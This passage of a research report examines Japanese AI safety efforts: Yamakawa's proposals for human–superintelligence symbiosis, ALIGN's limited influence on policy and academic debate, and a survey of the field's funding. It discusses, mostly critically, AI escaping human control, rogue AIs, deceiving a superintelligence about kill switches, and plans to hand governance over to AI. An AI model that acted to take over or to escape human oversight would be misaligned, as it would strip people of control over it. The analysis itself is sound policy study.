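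The game pools knowledge only because each side can reject the other's proposals, and people might have no such veto over a superintelligence. The project also planned to judge the whole system by its free energy, which is low when shared beliefs predict events well, but a society could be stable and predictable while treating people badly.

### Yamakawa's proposals for symbiosis

In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) called for a field of study on how humanity could live well alongside a superintelligence that it cannot control. He assumes that such an AI will probably arrive and that any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve itself. He argues that people should therefore look for ways to survive while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

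Yamakawa divides the research into three areas. The first, analysis of superintelligence, covers what it would want and when it would no longer need humans. The second, guidance, covers ways to influence it, such as simulations of how altruism develops among many agents, or a brain-like AI that could interpret between people and the superintelligence. The third, human enhancement, covers how people might adapt, such as through decentralised institutions, a new sense of purpose in a world without traditional work, and settlement in space.

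Some of these ideas conflict. Under guidance, Yamakawa suggests developing ways to attack a superintelligence, or deceiving it into believing that humans hold kill switches. He concedes that this could destroy trust between the two sides. The deception also seems unlikely to work because he has described it on a public website.

The proposals became more hopeful over the following year. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) included the well-being of AI among the field's aims. Yamakawa (2025) hypothesized in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions.

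The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto of 13 June 2025 is a single sentence presenting symbiosis as humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. Its LessWrong announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), contrasts this approach with the West's emphasis on guardrails and alignment, which may become less effective as AI grows more capable. It also appeals to a Japanese tradition of treating robots as companions.

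At the first public discussion of the Manifesto, Yamakawa named four things that symbiosis would need, according to the AI Alignment Network:

- ethics that AIs develop for themselves and that favour humanity
- an "immune system" of AIs that restrain rogue AIs
- a treaty for joint defence between humans and AIs
- decentralised human organisations that AIs trust

Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025) developed the first of these in *Emergent Machine Ethics*. They want to use game theory and simulations of learning agents to find out when cooperative ethics becomes evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents who behave differently cannot displace it. In their framework, AIs and people would evaluate each other's conduct, and an AI could refuse to help build weapons. Humans would give the first AIs their starting values through existing alignment methods, including imitation learning.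 The immune system would work alongside these measures, but the paper describes it only briefly. The framework is still theoretical, and the researchers hope for convergence on cooperative ethics but say that nobody can guarantee it.

The subject has at least attracted other researchers. Yamakawa helped organise a workshop on machine ethics at a large AI conference in Singapore in January 2026. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, 2026) reports that it received 23 submissions and accepted 11. The workshop also covered older approaches that use formal logic to specify and verify how a machine behaves, so not all the submissions were about ethics that AIs develop for themselves.

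### Objections

One reader of the LessWrong announcement objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment first, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. A supporter replied that the Manifesto implies spending more on alignment, and that it is meant to keep some chance of a good life if control fails, not to promise equality. But the critic's reading was fair, since the announcement describes humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms". The critic is also largely right about alignment. An AI that reliably cared about people would be aligned by most definitions, so Yamakawa still has to solve alignment, though by a different method.

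A more practical worry is that planning for lost control could weaken efforts to keep it. Money and researchers are scarce, and a government that hears control is impossible may stop trying. Yamakawa answered this well in his 2024 proposal by presenting the research as insurance, "humanity's last bastion of survival". He wrote that it might go unused, because superintelligence might be more than a century away, humanity might halt its development, or someone might yet find a way to control it.

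His later work makes that answer less convincing. Yamakawa and colleagues present control and symbiosis as alternatives, and they call continued control of a superintelligence "infeasible". At the July 2025 discussion, Yamakawa predicted that governance would pass from humans to a partnership and then to AI. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo go further and propose transferring leadership to a society of digital life. Handing over power is now part of the plan rather than insurance. Some of the research would still help people who want to keep control, particularly the work on giving AIs good starting values.

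It is also unclear why a superintelligence would keep cooperating with humans. When someone asked what humans could offer AIs, Yamakawa said that AIs could use the robustness biological societies have developed over long periods as a reference. But an AI could learn those lessons from records and then have no further use for the people. Cooperation is stable only if neither side would gain by breaking it, and an AI that could take over with little loss to itself would have no such deterrent. Symbiosis therefore seems to need something like Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, in which no AI can dominate the rest. Participants in the discussion also preferred many AIs with different values to one ruler. In the workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue (2026), an independent researcher, likewise judged the ecosystem the most promising of three scenarios.

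### How much of this is ALIGN's own work?

The empowerment paper is the easiest to attribute to ALIGN, because both authors list ALIGN as an affiliation. But Takahashi also lists RIKEN and Keio University, and a RIKEN programme funded part of the work. On the paper about science, Hayashi was the only ALIGN member among the five authors, and another author came from Araya. Yamakawa listed both the University of Tokyo and ALIGN as affiliations for the 2026 workshop.

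Other work belongs to members rather than to the organisation. Takahashi's scenarios date from five years before ALIGN was founded and list only his RIKEN and Keio affiliations. His map of ALIGN projects includes a preprint by Kanai and Fujisawa on a universal theory of consciousness, a subject Araya already researched. The Manifesto also began outside ALIGN. Yamakawa wrote that he had published it "personally", months before ALIGN set up its chapter.

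## Have the conference and ALIGN influenced Japanese policy and academic debate?

The 2023 conference and ALIGN have had a modest effect on academic debate in Japan, but there is no good evidence that either has changed government policy. ALIGN's chair advises a ministry, but he began doing so before ALIGN existed. The government's main decisions on AI safety also have simpler explanations.

Sharing a platform with officials is weak evidence that a group has influence, because it shows only that the officials accepted an invitation. Advising officials gives the group regular chances to make its case, though they may ignore it. A citation in an official document would show that someone in government found the group's work useful. The strongest evidence would be a decision that came out differently because of the group, such as a clause officials added after one of its members argued for it.

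Academic debate is a fairer measure of the conference than policy, because Conjecture wanted to excite Japanese researchers about alignment and prompt new research ideas. ALIGN was more ambitious, as Takahashi wanted alignment to be a normal part of policy discussion by the end of 2025.

### Sharing a platform

ALIGN's most prominent event with officials was the Open Forum on AI Governance, held in Yokohama on 30 June 2024. The forum was free and open to the public, and coincided with the start of a large international AI conference in the city. Its Japanese flyer lists ALIGN first among nine hosts because the hosts are in English alphabetical order. Takahashi and Kanai were two of the eight organisers. The other hosts included the JSAI and a RIKEN research centre, which could probably have attracted the same officials without ALIGN.

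The morning talks were about the dangers of future AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was to speak by video on catastrophic risks, including loss of control to a rogue AI. Takahashi followed, and then Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Two officials spoke in the afternoon, Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry and Akiko Murakami, director of Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute. Iida had chaired the working group behind the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 agreement on voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI. The last talk was a conversation between Kanai and Tallinn, who had also appeared together in the opening session of the 2023 conference.

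Russell and Murakami disagreed about regulation in the abstracts that OIST published. Russell argued that developers should build a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial to humans, but are moving in the opposite direction. "Regulation may be required to correct this mistake," he wrote. Murakami wrote that "hard regulation for AI safety is not appropriate" because AI changes so quickly, and that guidelines and information matter more.

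Murakami's argument works well against detailed technical rules, which may be out of date before they take effect. It is weaker against a general duty, such as requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, because such a duty need not mention any particular technology. Russell and Murakami also had different goals, with Russell worried about machines taking control and Murakami presenting safety as a condition for the widespread use of AI.

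The forum exposed two influential officials to the case for regulation, but both were frequent speakers, so their participation does not show that the forum influenced policy. For example, both also appeared at a symposium organised by the EU's delegation and the Swedish embassy on 5 September 2024, according to ESRP (2024), a University of Tokyo research programme.

A few days later, ALIGN held its own symposium to mark its establishment. A participant in ALIGN's online discussions wrote the next day that representatives of Japan AISI, the AI Governance Association (an industry body) and ALIGN had all said they wanted to work together. The participant described the three as representing government, industry and academia. This overstated ALIGN's standing, since it was a new volunteer group and Japan already had a long-established AI society.

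The good intentions do not seem to have led to a formal partnership. In slides from May 2026, Murakami listed thirteen government offices and ministries and five public research organisations as the institute's related bodies. The list included RIKEN, Takahashi's employer, but not ALIGN. Koskinen, who directs AI Safety Tokyo, said its collaboration with Japan AISI was mostly limited to running events together.

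### Advising a ministry

Takahashi advises the government through the communications ministry's expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Early membership lists give his posts at RIKEN and Keio University, and one also includes Kanai as head of Araya. The ministry was therefore consulting both of ALIGN's best-known founders before they founded it.

By October 2024, the ministry had begun listing Takahashi as ALIGN's representative director, as a member of the AI Governance Study Group, a smaller body under the same panel. The ministry's updated lists show that by November 2025 he had left the main panel but kept his seat on the study group. Yamakawa sat on both bodies as head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, and Kanai sat on neither.

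Membership of the study group is useful to ALIGN because the group helps update the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code that matters more in Japan than it would in a country with strict AI laws. In November 2025 Takahashi and Yamakawa were two of the group's 32 members. The membership list shows that the AI Governance Association also had a member and that Japan AISI was an observer. All three organisations from the September symposium were therefore represented in the group, though the ministry had invited them separately.

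On 2 December 2025, the study group discussed how the guidelines should deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The ministry's summary, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回） 議事概要* (2025), records that Takahashi and Yamakawa attended but attributes no remarks to either.

Other members raised the issues that ALIGN cares about. Yoichi Takizawa of Amazon Web Services warned of "alignment risk", meaning that an agent may produce roughly the result a person wanted but in a quite different way. His example was a two-legged robot that swings its arms for balance when told to take three steps forward. The swinging is usually harmless, but sometimes people need the arms to stay still.

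Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University with no known relation to ALIGN's Yusuke Hayashi, asked whether AI that sets its own goals might soon appear. He also worried that human approval could become a formality if agents alone narrowed down the options. A ministry official replied that the guidelines would, for now, treat agents as free to choose their means but not their goals. The official added that agents working together might alter one another's goals, and that the ministry would reconsider the wording if this happened.

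This exchange came 17 months after Takahashi set his 18-month target. A ministry panel could now discuss alignment without embarrassment, which was part of what he wanted. But ALIGN deserves little credit for this, since an Amazon executive and a lawyer had their own good reasons to worry about agents. The summary covers only the main exchanges at one meeting, so Takahashi or Yamakawa may have said more there or in private.

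### What the state decided

The government launched Japan AISI in February 2024. Japan AISI (2025) traces its origins to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed in May 2023, and to Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Official histories tend to leave out minor influences, but the timing also supports this account, since ALIGN was only a few months old and Britain and the United States were setting up similar institutes. The summit was a much more direct route than a fifty-person workshop for any Western concerns about advanced AI to reach the Japanese government.

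ChatGPT is an even simpler explanation for the new interest in AI policy. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had drafted a white paper on AI by 30 March 2023, less than three weeks after the conference. The draft opens with the "shock" of ChatGPT and quotes experts who expected AI to affect almost all white-collar work. It also presents the new models as a possible source of economic growth.

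The next major decision was the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025. Murakami summarised it the following day as a soft-law approach written into hard law. The Act sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every minister as a member. The state can investigate serious cases of misuse and offer guidance, advice and information when AI infringes people's rights, but the Act contains no penalties.

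Parliament thus chose an approach much closer to Murakami's position in Yokohama than to Russell's. Murakami had also been deputy chair of the Cabinet Office study group that did the preparatory work for the Act. None of the group's 14 members was an ALIGN officer. In June 2025, the minister for AI policy told a government council that the bill followed from the council's February interim report, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

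ALIGN could have influenced the Cabinet Office group indirectly through Susumu Hirano, who belonged to it and also chaired the ministry panel on which Takahashi sat. Hirano could have passed on an argument he had heard from Takahashi, but there is no sign that he did. The lack of penalties is not a defeat for ALIGN, because Takahashi spoke in Yokohama about building a research community and did not propose a law.

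The AI Basic Plan followed in December 2025. Officials had presented an outline of it at the study group's meeting that month, where members mainly asked how the new rules would fit with existing industry-specific laws. The government's new expert panel on AI strategy had first met in September. Its attendance record lists Murakami, Arisa Ema and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had all been on the Yokohama programme, but no ALIGN officer. They may have brought Bengio's or Russell's arguments to the panel, but Ema had already worked on AI ethics for a decade, so ALIGN is unlikely to have introduced her to the subject.

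There is little sign of ALIGN's ideas in official documents. Murakami's 69 slides on AI risk from May 2025 do not mention ALIGN or its research, and neither does the ministry's summary of the December meeting, though other documents may cite it. The slides cover loss of control only briefly. Controllability appears as one item under safety in the business guidelines, and the description of an international scientific report includes the point that AI systems are hard to control. Murakami also wrote, in large type, that AI's greatest risk is being too afraid to use it.

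That sentence helps explain why ALIGN has found policy so hard to influence. Murakami argued that cautious Japanese companies will adopt AI only once someone assures them it is safe, so in her account safety work helps AI to spread. The government has strong reasons to want this because Japan already has a labour shortage, and ALIGN's warnings about superintelligence have to compete with that problem. The Cabinet Office noted in July 2026 that the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people. Its main messages were about applying AI to social problems, especially in specialised industries and in robots. The ruling party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) likewise called for a shift from arguing over how strict regulation should be to "designing trust".

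It is also hard for volunteers to comment on policy at short notice. When the government consulted on a new draft of the AI Basic Plan in June 2026, it allowed less than a week for responses. Even the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation with its own policy department, complained that this was too short.

### Academic debate

The clearest sign of ALIGN's influence on research is at the JSAI's annual conference in May 2025. Ryota Takatsuki, who listed ALIGN and the University of Tokyo as affiliations, helped organise a session with five talks on the afternoon of 29 May. He was an author of two of them, one written with Kanai, Fujisawa and Sonia Joseph of the Mila institute in Montreal. This was a small presence at a large conference, but it shows a younger researcher bringing ALIGN's name into the country's main AI meeting. Araya may deserve as much credit as ALIGN, since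 Takatsuki, Kanai and Fujisawa all listed it as an affiliation on their joint talk.

Senior figures in the society have also taken up the subject. Satoshi Kurihara, its president in 2024, gave a talk in Yokohama titled "Alignment Difficulty of Scaling Swarm AI", about how large groups of machines, such as drones in formation, might behave unexpectedly. Matsubara, the first guest in Yamakawa's public discussions on symbiosis, is a former president of the society, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Working Group's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*. ALIGN sponsored that discussion, which was meant to help increase the Manifesto's signatories to thousands. ALIGN evidently has access to respected academics, though giving a talk or signing a statement takes far less commitment than changing one's research.

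Other alignment work came from outside ALIGN. At the JSAI's 2024 conference, Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi (2024) presented *AI alignment language*, which proposed a programming language for specifying an AI's goals and ethics. They called the language "Align", a name easily confused with the nonprofit's. Yoshizawa and Mogi appear instead on AI Safety Tokyo's list of members and guests.

Other than the conference and ALIGN, the main group whose work could explain the field's growth is AI Safety Tokyo, which started two months before the conference and ran a weekly seminar on new research. Many of its listed members worked for technology companies. Moon Nagai, who helped start the Slack channel after the conference, is also listed. AI Safety Tokyo hosted the Technical AI Safety Conference in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the event moved to Oxford, where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative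 hosted it with Noeon Research, a company whose staff were active in AI Safety Tokyo.

Koskinen treats the 2023 conference as the first in this series of annual meetings. The conference may have shown that foreign researchers would travel to Tokyo for such an event, but neither Araya nor Conjecture hosted the later meetings. The move to Oxford also makes the series weaker evidence of lasting change in Japan. Koskinen sees the move as both a compliment to the event and a sign that Tokyo lacked the money to keep it.

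Universities also had links to policymakers. At a University of Tokyo event on AI governance in March 2024, a speaker named Watanabe contrasted Japan's voluntary approach with the EU's laws and American reporting requirements for large models, then asked whether Japan should do nothing. Murakami spoke next (University of Tokyo, 2024). The event took place three months before the Yokohama forum, so ALIGN did not start the argument about regulation.

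Much of the best-supported academic safety research in Japan is about testing language models. In *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い* (2025), Satoshi Sekine invited others to join a national project to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Sekine works at the National Institute of Informatics and Japan AISI, and has worked on language processing for 38 years. Officials can use this kind of research, and it doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

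In 2025 Murakami told researchers that only they could close the gap between the "ultra-practical" and the "ultra-abstract" in the world's discussion of AI safety. Most of ALIGN's research is at the abstract end. She also said that Japan AISI could not easily give research grants but might pay for technical collaborators' travel, computing or outsourced work. An experiment based on the empowerment paper might be a good candidate for this support, since it would be cheap and produce results that others could check.

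### Koskinen's survey of the field

Koskinen gives the most detailed picture of the field in 2026, based on about 120 hours studying the finances and grant applications of Japanese safety groups. Koskinen counted only 2.5 full-time posts outside Japan AISI, which had about 30 employees. The groups could fill 44 posts in 2027 for an estimated additional $2.1 million, less than 4% of the $56 million in Japan AISI's latest supplementary budget.

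The estimate is plausible but probably a little low. It allows about $51,000 for each of the 41.5 extra posts ($2.1 million in total), while Koskinen puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000. Some of the new staff might cost less because they are junior or start partway through the year. Koskinen's own group would benefit, so the claim that the groups could use 44 people well calls for more caution than the count of existing posts.

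The survey describes a field that attracts plenty of interest but offers almost no careers. Japan had about 80 AI safety events in a year, and Shiba AI Lab, an unfunded group of around 35 researchers, had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. Yet people close to Koskinen had made 20 to 25 grant applications that year and won only small sums for venues. Koskinen knew roughly a dozen people who had come from abroad, worked on safety for six months and left the field when they could not find funding.

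Koskinen also wrote that AI risks, especially existential ones, were "almost unheard of" among politicians and the public. This is an impression, not a poll result, and it supports the case for more funding. Still, it is an awkward admission from an organiser after more than three years of seminars and conferences. Koskinen thought many decision-makers were willing to learn but had too little to read in Japanese. Groups such as ALIGN could help fill that gap fairly cheaply, and ALIGN's Japanese-speaking members are better placed to do so than the mostly English-speaking organisers of AI Safety Tokyo.
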